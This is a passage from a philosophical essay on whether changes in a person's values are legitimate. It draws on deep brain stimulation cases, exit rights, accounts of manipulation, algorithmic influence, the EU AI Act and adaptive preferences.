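Doctors have faced a similar problem with deep brain stimulation, which is used mostly to treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and a device in the chest that sends current through them. Anyone with the controls can switch the current off, and most of its effects on the mind then fade within hours.

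Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, described a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after his operation, the stimulation was making him manic, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. When his doctors adjusted the current, his mood became normal and his insight and judgment returned, but his movement symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. According to Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), the margin between the two conditions had shrunk as the disease progressed, until no setting avoided both.

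The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-minded but severely physically disabled, or in a psychiatric ward with stimulation, manic but able to move about and look after himself. His doctors judged him competent to decide when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose stimulation and, as he wished, entered a long-stay ward of the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment.

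The doctors needed a decision from someone who could understand the choice. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) uses the law of England and Wales as its example. That law requires a patient to be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. The man couldn't do this while manic, and any approval he gave in that state might have been a symptom of the stimulation. With the device off, he could also compare two conditions he had lived in. Pugh thinks this overcomes Paul's problem about transformative experiences, which is that people normally have to choose them without knowing what they are like.

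The case is not a clean example of value change, because mania disturbs mood and judgment. It does show that a person may be able to return to an earlier state without being able to ask for this competently. The man was able to return to his earlier state, and while there he chose a state in which he could no longer competently ask to return. The philosopher Walter Glannon, quoted in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter 2026), finds it paradoxical that an autonomous decision should take away the man's autonomy, including his capacity to choose later whether to continue. His doctors could lessen the problem by switching the device off occasionally and asking him again, although he would be bedridden each time he answered.

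Some philosophers question whether the unstimulated man should have made the final decision. In *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant*, Kraemer (2011) discusses Parkinson's patients who feel like themselves under stimulation and look back on their lives without it as a time of alienation. Other patients report the opposite. In *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013), Kraemer suggests that the Dutch man may have chosen stimulation because he, too, felt authentic only with the device on. If so, his doctors let him decide in a state in which he didn't feel like himself. A reply to Kraemer on the blog Myth of Medicine (2013) argues that autonomy requires both competence and authenticity, in which case testing competence alone is not enough.

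Richter fairly objects that Kraemer is speculating, since nobody has the patient's own account of how he felt. The man may simply have dreaded spending the rest of his life in bed. But that explanation raises a different doubt, because switching off the device removed the effects of the current without putting him in a neutral state. As Meier and D'Sa note, he had to decide while suffering from debilitating symptoms. Immobility might have led him to give up too much for the ability to walk, or it might have taught him what walking was worth.

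His choice also hid the difficulty, because he presumably wanted the same thing when he was manic. If he had chosen the nursing home, the doctors would have had to follow his unstimulated decision and keep the current low, even though he might have begged them to leave it alone whenever it was high. They would still have had a good reason to follow that decision, because he could weigh the options only when he was unstimulated. That reason doesn't depend on the unstimulated man being his earlier or more natural self.

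Meier and D'Sa imagine a patient whom this reason does not help. Ruth has Parkinson's disease, and her stimulator improves her movement but lowers her mood. She then develops bowel cancer. She is legally competent whether the device is on or off. With it on, she feels pessimistic and prefers a simple operation that would make her more comfortable without removing the cancer. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove it.

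Ruth's doctors could follow the decision she makes in her usual state, but her usual state may change after the operation. They could follow her latest decision, which may reflect a temporary adjustment to the current, or her earliest, which she made with the least time to think. Meier and D'Sa also suggest looking for a treatment that she would accept in either state, much as Carroll and colleagues gave every possible self a veto, but there may be no such treatment. Their most careful proposal is to record her reasons word for word in one state, wait until the current has taken effect or worn off, ask her again, and then show her what she said before. Even this might not settle which decision to follow, because she always reads the record with the device either on or off.

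They don't choose between these methods, and perhaps nobody can in general. Still, Ruth is in a better position if she has heard both sets of reasons than if she has heard only her own latest thoughts. Before taking the first pill, the employees could put themselves in the same position by writing down what they would miss.

A change may also become harder to undo over time. Pugh reports that some people who had more than four and a half years of stimulation for movement disorders kept the benefits after it stopped, perhaps because their brains had reorganised. An earlier study found no such lasting effect after six months. Pugh isn't troubled by this, since patients have years to get used to the treatment or end it. That seems right for improved movement, but it is less convincing for a change in values, because a person who is getting used to new values may also be losing the wish to go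 back.

### The right to leave a group

Political philosophers have long debated a similar problem in religious and cultural communities. Many hold that a community may live by its own rules, even strict ones, if its members are free to leave. Chandran Kukathas takes this view furthest. According to Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, he regards the right to leave as the individual's only fundamental right and as enough protection against oppression by the group. For Kukathas, people are free if they may act on their preferences, whatever those are and however they acquired them.

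By this standard the company's employees are free, since they may walk to the bowl whenever they want. Kukathas accepts such results because his rule lets members speak for themselves. If outsiders could discount people's wish to stay, they could break up any community whose members seemed too content.

Susan Moller Okin argues in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that a formal right to leave a group is not enough without a realistic ability to use it. Girls and women often lack that ability, so they are less free to leave than men in the same group. Parekh, in *A Varied Moral World*, summarises her as saying that many cultures condition women to think little of themselves and accept a subordinate place. A contributor to Boston Review accepts that a woman's right to leave a religious order is crucial, but doubts that it is sufficient when the order's teaching has shaped her since girlhood.

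Fagan describes several ways a group can keep its members. It can forbid what they want to do, or punish it heavily, such as by banishment. It can also form people so thoroughly that leaving would mean becoming someone else. Fagan illustrates this with Sawitri Saharso's research on married women in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. These women have the same legal right to divorce as anyone else. But many grew up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally, and families who feared disgrace often refused to take back women who had left abusive husbands. One woman said, "My culture is like blood coursing through every vein in my body."

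She went on to call the honour she was supposed to uphold false, and to say that a woman who abandons this path faces slander and has to bear it alone. She could evidently want a different life, but she lacked somewhere to go and people who would still speak to her. Money, housing and a few loyal relatives would have helped her a great deal. They would not help a woman who had never been able to imagine disobeying. Okin's distinction between a formal and a realistic right covers both women, but they need different help.

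Fagan's idea that identity can be a constraint should be applied with care. Leaving any deep commitment changes who a person is, and a contented nun or a devoted violinist might feel lost without it. If that alone made people unable to leave, nobody could hold a deep value freely. A better test is whether members can consider leaving and take seriously what they find. The convert's decision to stay after reading his community's critics is better evidence that he could have left if some other members do leave after reading them.

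### Changes that nobody can take back

A strict requirement that changes in values be reversible would exclude many acceptable ones. Parents can't return to the outlook they had before they loved their child, and most would be horrified by a drug that restored it. Similarly, a student who reads survivors' accounts of a famine may come to care about distant strangers, and she can't unread those accounts. Requiring her to be able to recover her old indifference would rule out much of education.

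Requiring only that people be able to stop partway would exclude some changes that seem legitimate. The student and the parents would meet the requirement, since the student could have closed the book after the first chapter and the parents could have changed their minds before conceiving. But a single photograph in a newspaper can make someone care about a war too quickly for them to interrupt the change, and that person has no complaint against the newspaper. Other changes are more dangerous to abandon halfway than to complete, like crossing the hanging bridge that Ammann's reader described.

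The ability to want to return is harder to give up as a requirement. A father has it if he could still recognise a reason for regret if there was one, even if nothing could talk him out of loving his daughter. Parents usually can, and some love their children but wish they had never had them. The student can also decide later that one of the accounts was propaganda and that it moved her more than it should have. The company's pill left its staff unable to have such thoughts.

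So reversibility, at least in the sense of being able to stop or go back, doesn't seem strictly necessary for legitimacy. A more moderate view is that irreversible changes should be allowed, but with stronger safeguards beforehand. Medicine already works roughly like this. Surgeons sometimes treat severe psychiatric disorders by permanently destroying a small area of brain tissue, and the law requires special protections for these operations. As Pugh recounts, Devan Stahl and colleagues want the same protections for psychiatric patients who receive deep brain stimulation, partly because inserting the electrodes can cause irreparable damage. Pugh replies that how much a permanent effect matters is also relevant, since a scar from minor surgery is less serious than the loss of a limb. A permanent benefit can even be better than one that depends on maintaining a device. Legal protections have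 sometimes lagged behind new treatments. In *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act*, Pugh, Aziz and colleagues (2019) found that doctors in England and Wales could lawfully use stimulation for psychiatric disorders without the patient's consent.

The safeguards for a change in values might include time to think, advice from someone with nothing to gain, and a trial of whatever part of the change can be tried. It makes sense to demand these of a clinic or sect that sets out to change people, but doing the same to a couple who want a baby would be intolerable.

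Advance instructions are a less promising safeguard. A patient might tell his doctors to remove the stimulator if his personality changes badly. Richter thinks such instructions could help if he became untreatably manic. But if "only" his personality had changed, Richter thinks removing the device would be far too intrusive, whatever the patient had said before. The instructions would then fail in the case he most wanted them for. An agreement to switch the device off for a day and ask him again would be gentler, because it wouldn't decide the matter in favour of his old values, but he could refuse that too. Meier and D'Sa insist that doctors may recommend switching off a competent patient's stimulator but may not require it.

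People can also ask those who have already changed, but the answers are much more informative for some changes than for others. Someone deciding whether to have children can find parents who are delighted, parents who are exhausted and a few who regret it, while someone deciding whether to take the company's pill will find a thousand colleagues who recommend it. The prospective parent can make the better-informed choice, even though parenthood is permanent and the pill has an antidote.

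## Whether the change was brought about by manipulation

The employees who took the pill at least knew what it would do to them. If the company had told them it was a vitamin, most people would call that manipulation, and the free antidote by the lifts wouldn't be much of a defence. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and a ban on it would exclude different changes in values under different definitions.

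Three cases help compare their accounts. In the first, Nell's father wants her to care about the family farm. Every Sunday he tells her how tired he is and that her grandfather would have wept to see the place without her. She feels guilty, though she has done nothing wrong, and starts spending her weekends there. Two years later she loves the farm for its own sake.

The second case is Finley's, with one detail added. Suppose the video platform's software tested many sequences of clips, detected that people with a new passion watch more, and selected the jazz clips for that reason. Nobody at the company picked jazz, and Finley cannot find out why the clips keep appearing.

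In the third case, a famine survivor speaks at a school. Everything she says is true, and she weeps as she says it. She hopes her listeners will come to care about people far away, and one of them does.

### Five accounts of manipulation

Most people would probably call the father manipulative, acquit the survivor and hesitate over Finley. No account matches all of these reactions easily.

| Account | What makes influence manipulative | Nell's father | Finley's clips | The survivor |
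|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | It works without the person's reasoning | No | Unclear | No |
| Trickery | It leads the person into a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a similar fault | Yes, if the guilt is undeserved | Only if the clips mislead | No |
| Pressure | It makes refusal costly, without amounting to coercion | Yes | No | No |
| Covert influence | The person doesn't notice it and couldn't easily do so | No | Yes | No |
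| Indifference to reasons | The influencer doesn't care whether the method shows the person reasons | Yes | Yes | No |

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason is attractive because people usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the clearest examples are subliminal advertising and hypnosis as people imagine them, though their real power is almost certainly much smaller. Nell's father doesn't bypass her reason, since she thinks hard about what he tells her. A looser version would count any non-rational influence as manipulation, but that would include the survivor's tears and even dressing up for a job interview. One could reply that fitting emotions are part of reason, but one would then have to say which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to what the account was supposed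 to explain.

Trickery accounts of manipulation extend the idea of deception. A liar gives someone a false belief, while a manipulator may also make them feel undeserved guilt or fix their attention on something that hardly matters. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about whose standards determine whether such a state is faulty. On one version, manipulators try to produce a state that they themselves regard as faulty. Nell's father would then be innocent of trickery if he sincerely believed she ought to feel guilty, and so would the leaders of Elsa's cult if they thought drugged rapture was the proper response to jazz. On another version, the standard is objective, so sincerity is no excuse, but applying the standard requires judging how much guilt a daughter ought to feel.

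Some philosophers think of manipulation as pressure, because tactics such as nagging and sulking often deceive nobody. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. This kind of pressure falls between persuasion and coercion. Most philosophers who hold this view claim only that some manipulation works this way, and several define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. That definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common.

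Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This fits Finley's case well but not Nell's, because a guilt trip is hard to miss. Other philosophers suggest that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager nagging for a new phone doesn't hide their intention. If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, a ban on it would also add little to the requirement that people be able to see what is changing them.

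In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent. They choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see reasons. We can test for this by asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had revealed no reasons. Nell's father would have used anything that brought her home. The survivor presumably weeps because the events were terrible, and she would have spoken differently if her tears had kept people from understanding them. Klenk allows that emotions can reveal reasons, so the account doesn't require her to speak without emotion.

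This covers both Nell and Finley with a single idea, but it has a drawback. Klenk counts a politician as manipulative if she gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but cares only about winning. Suppose Daniel's friend wanted nothing but company at concerts, and would have put something in Daniel's drink if that had been easier. Klenk's test would count the friend's influence as manipulation. Yet Daniel still spent those weeks listening attentively, and he loves the music for the same reasons as in the original case. It would be strange to doubt his new love of jazz because of the friend's attitude, even though that attitude is a fair reason to think less of the friend. Klenk's account therefore seems better suited to judging people who influence others than to judging the resulting changes in values.

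### Software that nobody told to manipulate

*Autonomy and online manipulation* describes a common argument that online technologies manipulate their users and therefore undermine their autonomy. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) objects that standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude that is missing from much of what algorithms do. The software behind Finley's clips had no intentions or attitudes, and its engineers wanted people to keep watching.

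There is some reason to think that manipulation requires an intention. The philosopher Marcia Baron observes that it would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone by saying that one hadn't meant to or realised it (cited in Jongepier and Klenk 2022, *Online manipulation*). But Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan would honestly deny that this was her aim. If Joan is manipulative, manipulation doesn't require a conscious intention.

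Joan at least has motives, even if she doesn't recognise them. For software, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers several options, including dropping the requirement of intention, saying that software manipulates only in a loose sense, and looking for carelessness in its designers. The last seems the most sensible for Finley, because the engineers set the software to keep people watching and didn't check how it did so.

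The company can't defend its choice just by saying that it had to show Finley something, because needing to show something doesn't excuse every way of choosing what to show. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with the story of Jones, who is on a packed subway train with a rival for the same job. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump his rival out of the door just before it closes. Finley's case is milder, because the company didn't set out to harm anyone, but the same point applies.

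### From a single choice to a lasting value

Most accounts of manipulation concern how one person gets another to do something. Alan Ware's 1981 definition, discussed in *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021), is an exception because it expressly includes changes to a person's "tastes, lifestyle, values". Philosophers of free will usually use the word for what the encyclopedia calls global manipulation, which means reprogramming most of a person's mind at once, as the dean's brainwashers did to Beth. Ordinary manipulation uses everyday methods such as flattery and guilt.

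Nell and Finley fall between the two kinds of manipulation, since ordinary methods gave each of them one lasting value. Ordinary methods can also have an almost global result. A year of evenings of flattery changed most of what the lonely student who joined the strict religious community cared about, though no single evening did. Few philosophers have explored how the two kinds of manipulation are related.

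The pressure account is harder to apply to values than to choices. Pressure can get Nell to the farm on a Saturday, but it can't directly make her love the place. Perhaps she came to love it through the early mornings and the animals. The encyclopedia describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and improves her ability to reflect critically on herself. The teacher interfered with the student's choice of class, but the values she formed through months of reading and argument needn't be a product of manipulation. The same is true of Nell if guilt only got her to visit the farm.

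Alternatively, Nell may love the farm because her father has convinced her that any decent daughter would, in which case his manipulation has shaped the value itself. It would help to know whether she would still love the farm if she concluded that she had never had anything to feel guilty about. She might need some time to find out, and her father acted the same way in both cases.

Noggle has more recently tried to unite trickery and pressure by saying that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. Tricked people form a faulty belief or emotion, while pressured people act against their own better judgment. This account fits Nell's first weekend, when she went to the farm although she thought she should stay at home and revise for an exam. It fits her second year less well, because by then she thinks it best to go.

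Trickery accounts have a different difficulty with values because they need some idea of what makes a value faulty. If a faulty value is just a bad one, the legitimacy of a change depends on how good its result is, and a cult could trick people into loving fine music without doing anything illegitimate. Trickery theorists can avoid this by looking for false beliefs and unfitting emotions in the process that led to the new value.

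Manipulated values are also harder to correct. A man who has fallen for a salesman's tricks may realise it when the vacuum cleaner arrives and doesn't work. If years of advertising have made him care about owning things, no similar event will reveal the manipulation. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) make a related comparison in *Autonomy by Design*, their study of people who rely on AI systems for decisions. When such a system weakens people's skills, removing it may be enough to restore them, but when people's values have changed, the damage is harder to detect and part of the person may resist the repair.

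### A smoker who asks for hypnosis

Suppose a woman who has tried for years to quit smoking asks a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust her, and suppose hypnosis could reliably do this. The hypnotist bypasses her reasoning, makes her feel perhaps more disgust than tobacco warrants, and does so while she is unable to notice. Several of the accounts would count this as manipulation if she hadn't asked for it, but because she did, hardly anyone would say that he wronged her.

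One explanation is that her consent stops the hypnosis from being manipulation at all. This follows from the political theorist Robert Goodin's definition, on which, as Noggle explains, manipulation must be both deceptive and contrary to what the person would otherwise have wanted. Another explanation is that the hypnotist did manipulate her but had her permission. Klenk would presumably prefer this, since he thinks lovers can manipulate each other without doing anything wrong. The two explanations differ mostly in wording, as long as the condition on legitimacy excludes only manipulation the person hasn't consented to.

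Sarah Buss argues that people who govern themselves wouldn't reject all manipulation even if they could, because romance, among other things, often involves it. But the smoker actually asked for hypnosis, while a suitor who relies on what a sensible woman *would* accept has only his own opinion of what that is.

Now suppose the woman never asked to be hypnotized. Her husband pays the hypnotist to treat her in her sleep, and she wakes up disgusted by cigarettes and delighted to be free of them. She approves of the result as much as if she had arranged it but, like Elsa, she can still object to the method. Even if she later forgives her husband, he acted without her permission. In the original story, she might come to miss smoking and wish she had never gone to the hypnotist. She would then disapprove of the result but have no complaint about the method.

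Consent to a method covers only what the person agreed to. If the hypnotist also gave her a craving for expensive follow-up sessions, her request wouldn't excuse it. Her request would also count for little if he had first frightened her with a fake scan of her lungs, because medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation can invalidate consent. One therefore has to ask how the hypnotist got her consent before relying on it. This needn't lead to an endless series of questions, since she may have made up her mind before she heard of him.

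She can even consent to being deceived. Suppose she asks her brother to tell her that the shops have run out of cigarettes whenever she sounds tempted. She agrees to the lies in general without knowing which of his statements will be lies, because a lie she recognised wouldn't help her. If he lies about their parents' will, her agreement doesn't cover that lie.

The smoker is a fairly easy case because she already valued her health more than cigarettes, and the hypnosis only removed a craving that got in the way. A man who asks a hypnotist to make him share his wife's religion is asking for a new value. Because he consented, the hypnotist can't be accused of tricking him. But he agreed for the sake of his marriage, before he could know what it was like to believe, and his new faith may be unconnected to anything he has understood about the religion. If so, he can't claim to have been persuaded,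 even though he wasn't manipulated against his will.

### Whether there has to be a manipulator

Buijsman and colleagues are mainly concerned with changes that no one notices, not even the person whose values change. They describe practical identity as the central commitments that shape how a person sees the world, deliberates and acts. People can judge whether a new value fits this identity only if they could, in principle, notice that their values have shifted. The experiments with slanted writing assistants suggest that people can absorb the slant without realising it. Buijsman and colleagues argue that if many such shifts accumulate, people may end up with values that conflict with their deepest commitments and that they never had a chance to reject.

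Suppose a doctor is trained to take her time with patients, then works for ten years with a system that ranks patients by how soon she can discharge them. She gradually comes to care about speed for its own sake. The system's designers wanted shorter queues and didn't think about what doctors value. Buijsman and colleagues would count the change in her values as inauthentic if she couldn't have become aware of it.

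In a 2025 commentary, the philosopher Ron Aboodi objected that inauthentic shifts in values may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but aren't a problem in themselves. The case of the woman who moved abroad and came to value her privacy without noticing the change supports his view, since few people would think anything had gone wrong. People probably wouldn't object either if the doctor had just as unknowingly become kinder to patients. Perhaps the doctor's new value or the designers' carelessness bothers people, rather than any loss of authenticity.

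Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, reply that becoming alienated from one's identity is itself a problem, and that designers of AI systems should take it into account. They require only that a person could become aware of a shift, not that the person does, and the woman abroad could have noticed hers.

A case without technology helps their side more. Suppose a drug for high blood pressure slowly makes a man care less about his friends, and no doctor has yet discovered this. Nobody has manipulated him or even been careless. If he found out and was appalled, it would be strange to tell him that nothing was wrong with the change because nobody intended it. Aboodi could answer that losing one's friends is bad however it happens. But if the man had lost them through a quarrel, he wouldn't have the same reason to distrust his indifference.

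Manipulation therefore doesn't seem to be the only thing that can go wrong with the way a value changes. Aboodi is still right that it makes a difference. The man on the drug has reason to reconsider his values, but he has nobody to complain about, as Nell has her father. Buijsman and colleagues blurred the distinction between manipulation and other causes in their first paper by calling the gradual erosion of authentic values an especially worrying type of manipulation. If every such erosion counts as manipulation, Aboodi can accept all their examples and keep his thesis.

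In their first paper, Buijsman and colleagues worried most about people outside the West, because ChatGPT's answers tend to match American norms and values. Aboodi objected that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. If so, that concern is an awkward basis for protecting people in other societies. In reply, Buijsman and colleagues cite evidence that language models align with American cultural values. The evidence supports their claim about where the influence comes from, but it doesn't show that people elsewhere would object to that influence as inauthentic.

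They may object to it in other terms. A grandmother might be upset that her grandson, after years of taking advice from a chatbot, has stopped consulting the family about important decisions. She might think he owed it to his relatives to stay as he was, without having any theory about his true self. So even if Aboodi is right about culture, people can object to a change that involved no manipulation, though they wouldn't explain what is wrong with it as Buijsman and colleagues do.

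### When the definition assumes the answer

If "manipulation" just means illegitimate influence, a rule against manipulation doesn't explain what makes influence illegitimate. Saying that the cult manipulated Elsa would only mean that it influenced her illegitimately, so it couldn't explain why her change was illegitimate. The philosopher Allen Wood compares such definitions to defining murder as wrongful homicide. Calling a killing murder in that sense doesn't explain why it was wrong. Wood would rather use words like "manipulation" for facts about a situation that could be reasons for condemning it.

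Jongepier and Klenk discuss Wood's example of a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of having security guards drag him out. Many people would applaud the politician, which suggests that the word "manipulation" doesn't always imply condemnation. Even if it usually does, a definition can explain why without stating that manipulation is wrong. For instance, it can mention deception, which people have separate reasons to dislike.

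The covert influence and pressure accounts avoid circularity most easily. We can find out whether Finley could have discovered the company's strategy, or what Nell would have lost by staying at home, before deciding whether either change was legitimate. The strict version of the bypassing account also avoids circularity. But each of these accounts misses cases that most people would call manipulation.

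The trickery account and Klenk's both rely on standards, such as when guilt is deserved or when a speech helps people see reasons. People can disagree about these standards, but they don't concern whether an influence was legitimate, so relying on them isn't circular. An account can become circular when someone stretches it to fit a difficult case. To explain what is wrong with the politician who argues insincerely for the environment, a trickery theorist might say that she gets voters to break a rule against acting on insincere influence. Klenk points out that manipulation would then mean something close to getting people to break a rule against being manipulated.

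Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a single definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practice it often matters more to identify the feature of an influence that makes people call it manipulative and ask whether that feature is objectionable. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Looking for the specific objection works well for changes in values. Nell can object to guilt she didn't deserve, Finley to a strategy nobody disclosed, and Elsa to the drugs, all without using the word "manipulation". A ban on manipulation is then shorthand for several requirements, some of which may be more serious to break than others.

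### What European law forbids

Legislators have to act before philosophers agree on what manipulation is, and Cass Sunstein argues that an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right against it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes this kind of approach. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

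The Act's preamble adds that the company needn't have intended the harm, and that ordinary lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself. In guidelines issued in February 2025, the European Commission distinguishes lawful persuasion from manipulation mainly by its openness and respect for people's autonomy. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as people get accurate information and can choose freely. An AI system that honestly presented the survivor's testimony would meet this standard.

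Finley's platform would probably fall outside the ban too, even with its hidden strategy, because a love of jazz causes no one significant harm. The law is about decisions and their consequences, so a change in someone's values matters only if it leads to a harmful decision.

Article 5 doesn't make a person's later approval a defence. Consent beforehand matters in a limited way, since the preamble protects lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment, that follow medical standards and have the patient's explicit consent. That might cover an AI system that helped the smoker in a clinic, but not one that her husband secretly used on her at night. In practice, later approval could still protect a company, because people who are happy with their new values are unlikely to report whoever gave them those values.

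## Hard cases for the three conditions

Some changes in a person's values seem suspect even though the person could notice the change, could stop or undo it, and was not manipulated into it. Other changes meet none of these three conditions and seem fine. The conditions therefore seem neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy, which is a problem for using them in place of the person's approval. The reason for replacing approval is that people who are glad of their new values seldom complain about how they acquired them.

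### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes that he can't reach, so he declares that they are too green and fit only for louts. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls preferences like the fox's adaptive, because they adjust to what is available. The fox has made a factual mistake if he comes to believe that the grapes are unripe, but if he loses his taste for grapes, that is closer to a change in values.

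Suppose Marta wants to be a doctor in a country whose medical schools admit only men. Nobody tries to talk her out of it. Over several years her interest fades, and she starts to find doctors cold and to care about her garden instead. She could have noticed the change by thinking about what she used to want, and could probably have revived her ambition by borrowing a medical textbook. Nobody manipulated her, since the schools wanted to keep women out, not to change what they cared about. Yet it is uncomfortable to say that nothing went wrong.

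Elster argues against the utilitarian view that a society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps him away from grapes he considers sour. But he considers them sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping him away. Similarly, the medical schools can't defend their rule by pointing out that Marta no longer wants to apply. If people's wants adapted perfectly to any situation, every policy would satisfy them equally, so their satisfaction couldn't show which policy was best.

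Elster distinguishes such cases from character planning, in which people deliberately shape their wants to fit their circumstances, as Stoics and Buddhists do. A man who can't afford to travel might set out to learn the birds and footpaths near his home. Colburn (2011) explains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster noticed that people who adapt without realising it tend to give up more than they need to and to belittle what they can't have, while planners can adjust exactly as far as necessary and usually do it by finding more to like in what they can have.

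Colburn doubts that Elster found the essential difference between adaptation and deliberate planning. Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but planning has causes too. Elster also says that adaptation happens behind the person's back, but so does getting hungry or sleepy, which hardly threatens anyone's autonomy. Finally, Elster says that drives produce adaptation, whereas desires about one's own desires guide planning. Colburn replies that such a desire can itself be an adaptation, as when a woman in a chauvinistic society comes to wish she were more obedient.

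Colburn's own answer is that adaptation is covert, meaning that its cause explains the preference only while the person doesn't know about it. The fox can't go on calling the grapes sour once he realises he says so only because he can't reach them. But the man with the bird book can tell anyone what he is doing and carry on doing it. Colburn thinks covert influences keep people from deciding for themselves what is valuable, even when nobody is doing the influencing.

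Luc Bovens proposed a different test in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), where he argued that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. A fox who likes ripe grapes in general but not these ripe grapes has incoherent preferences. The test rules out the fox's change but not Marta's, because she has lost interest in medicine altogether and her preferences are consistent.

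Colburn's idea suggests a stricter observability condition, under which a change is legitimate only if it could survive the person's learning what caused it. Marta's change might not survive, because if she realised why doctors had begun to seem cold, she might want to be one again. But she might realise this and still prefer her garden, having found good reasons to love it in the meantime. Colburn would then say her preference has a new explanation, which is not hidden from her.

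Some troubling cases meet even this stricter condition. Colburn mentions David Zimmerman's worry about self-abnegation, in which people with very few options consciously rid themselves of the desires that make them unhappy. Suppose Marta knows that no medical school will ever take her and trains herself to stop minding. Her story is still sad, even though she sees exactly what is happening, she can stop whenever she likes, and nobody is manipulating her.

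The best response is probably to accept that this change is legitimate and blame the schools. Marta dealt sensibly with an injustice, and it would be insulting to tell her that her love of gardening doesn't count. But her contentment doesn't excuse the rule she had to adapt to. Someone's values can change through an acceptable process even though somebody treated her unfairly, and judging the process can miss the unfairness. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that Elster's fox illustrates only one kind of adaptation. A girl who had never heard of a woman doctor might never want to become one. There would then be no change to judge, though the injustice would be at least as great.

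Some philosophers defend many adaptive preferences as fully rational. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love teaching needn't be deceiving herself, and most people's careers and favourite foods depend partly on what was available to them. On one version of this defence, the person's approval on reflection distinguishes good adaptations from bad ones. This makes endorsement decisive again, but someone who has learned to expect very little, like Celie in *The Color Purple*, may approve of her own low expectations.

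### Willing servility

Perhaps the trouble sometimes lies in the value itself. Some philosophers hold that certain values, such as wanting to be subservient, can't be autonomous whatever their history. Others defend content-neutral accounts, under which a value's content can't disqualify it from being autonomous. Gerald Dworkin thinks an autonomous person can be a tyrant or a slave, and Christman agrees that people could autonomously form any desire, however slavish.

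Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who grew up believing that she should obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but wishes she had no such disobedient desires. On Dworkin's account, which gives authority to higher-order desires, she would govern herself better by suppressing her reluctance. Friedman finds this implausible because the reluctance may be the more independent of the two desires.

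Colburn argues that we are uneasy because we suspect that somebody brainwashed the woman or that she adapted to a society with few places for independent women. We have to change that history to test whether the content of her values matters on its own. Suppose a 40-year-old barrister, whose parents always encouraged her to think for herself, decides after years of reflection that she wants to obey her husband. Nobody has pressured her, and she has read the feminist objections.

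Anyone who still finds the barrister's new value suspect can't object to how she came to hold it. A defender of content-neutrality can reply that nuns and soldiers also promise obedience, and that people who distrust the barrister's value are imagining a history that the example rules out. This is a good reply, but it overlooks one way content can matter. If the barrister comes to value wanting only what her husband wants, he decides whether she ever reconsiders. A soldier's obedience covers his conduct rather than his opinions, and it ends when he leaves the army. The barrister's new value could therefore fail the reversibility condition because of its content, even though she formed it freely.

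This objection would apply equally if her husband were a saint, so it doesn't depend on the view that obedience is bad. It also doesn't count against a woman who values obedience but would give it up if her husband became cruel.

### Children

Small children can't meet the conditions at all, yet few people would call the change in a three-year-old's values illegitimate when her parents teach her to share. She doesn't know that they are shaping her values, she can't move out, and they may have offered her a biscuit for sharing.

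The political philosopher Matthew Clayton argues in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), and again in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing* (2013), that much ordinary parenting is illegitimate. He thinks parents may not enrol their children in a comprehensive doctrine, which is Rawls's term for a religion or another controversial view of how to live. Enrolment includes baptising a child, or encouraging her to pray and believe, so that she will take up the faith. The rule also forbids atheists from raising a child to reject religion. As Hohl (2025) explains in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, the rule depends on the parents' aim, so Clayton would allow parents to feed a child meat for a balanced diet but not to make her a committed meat-eater.

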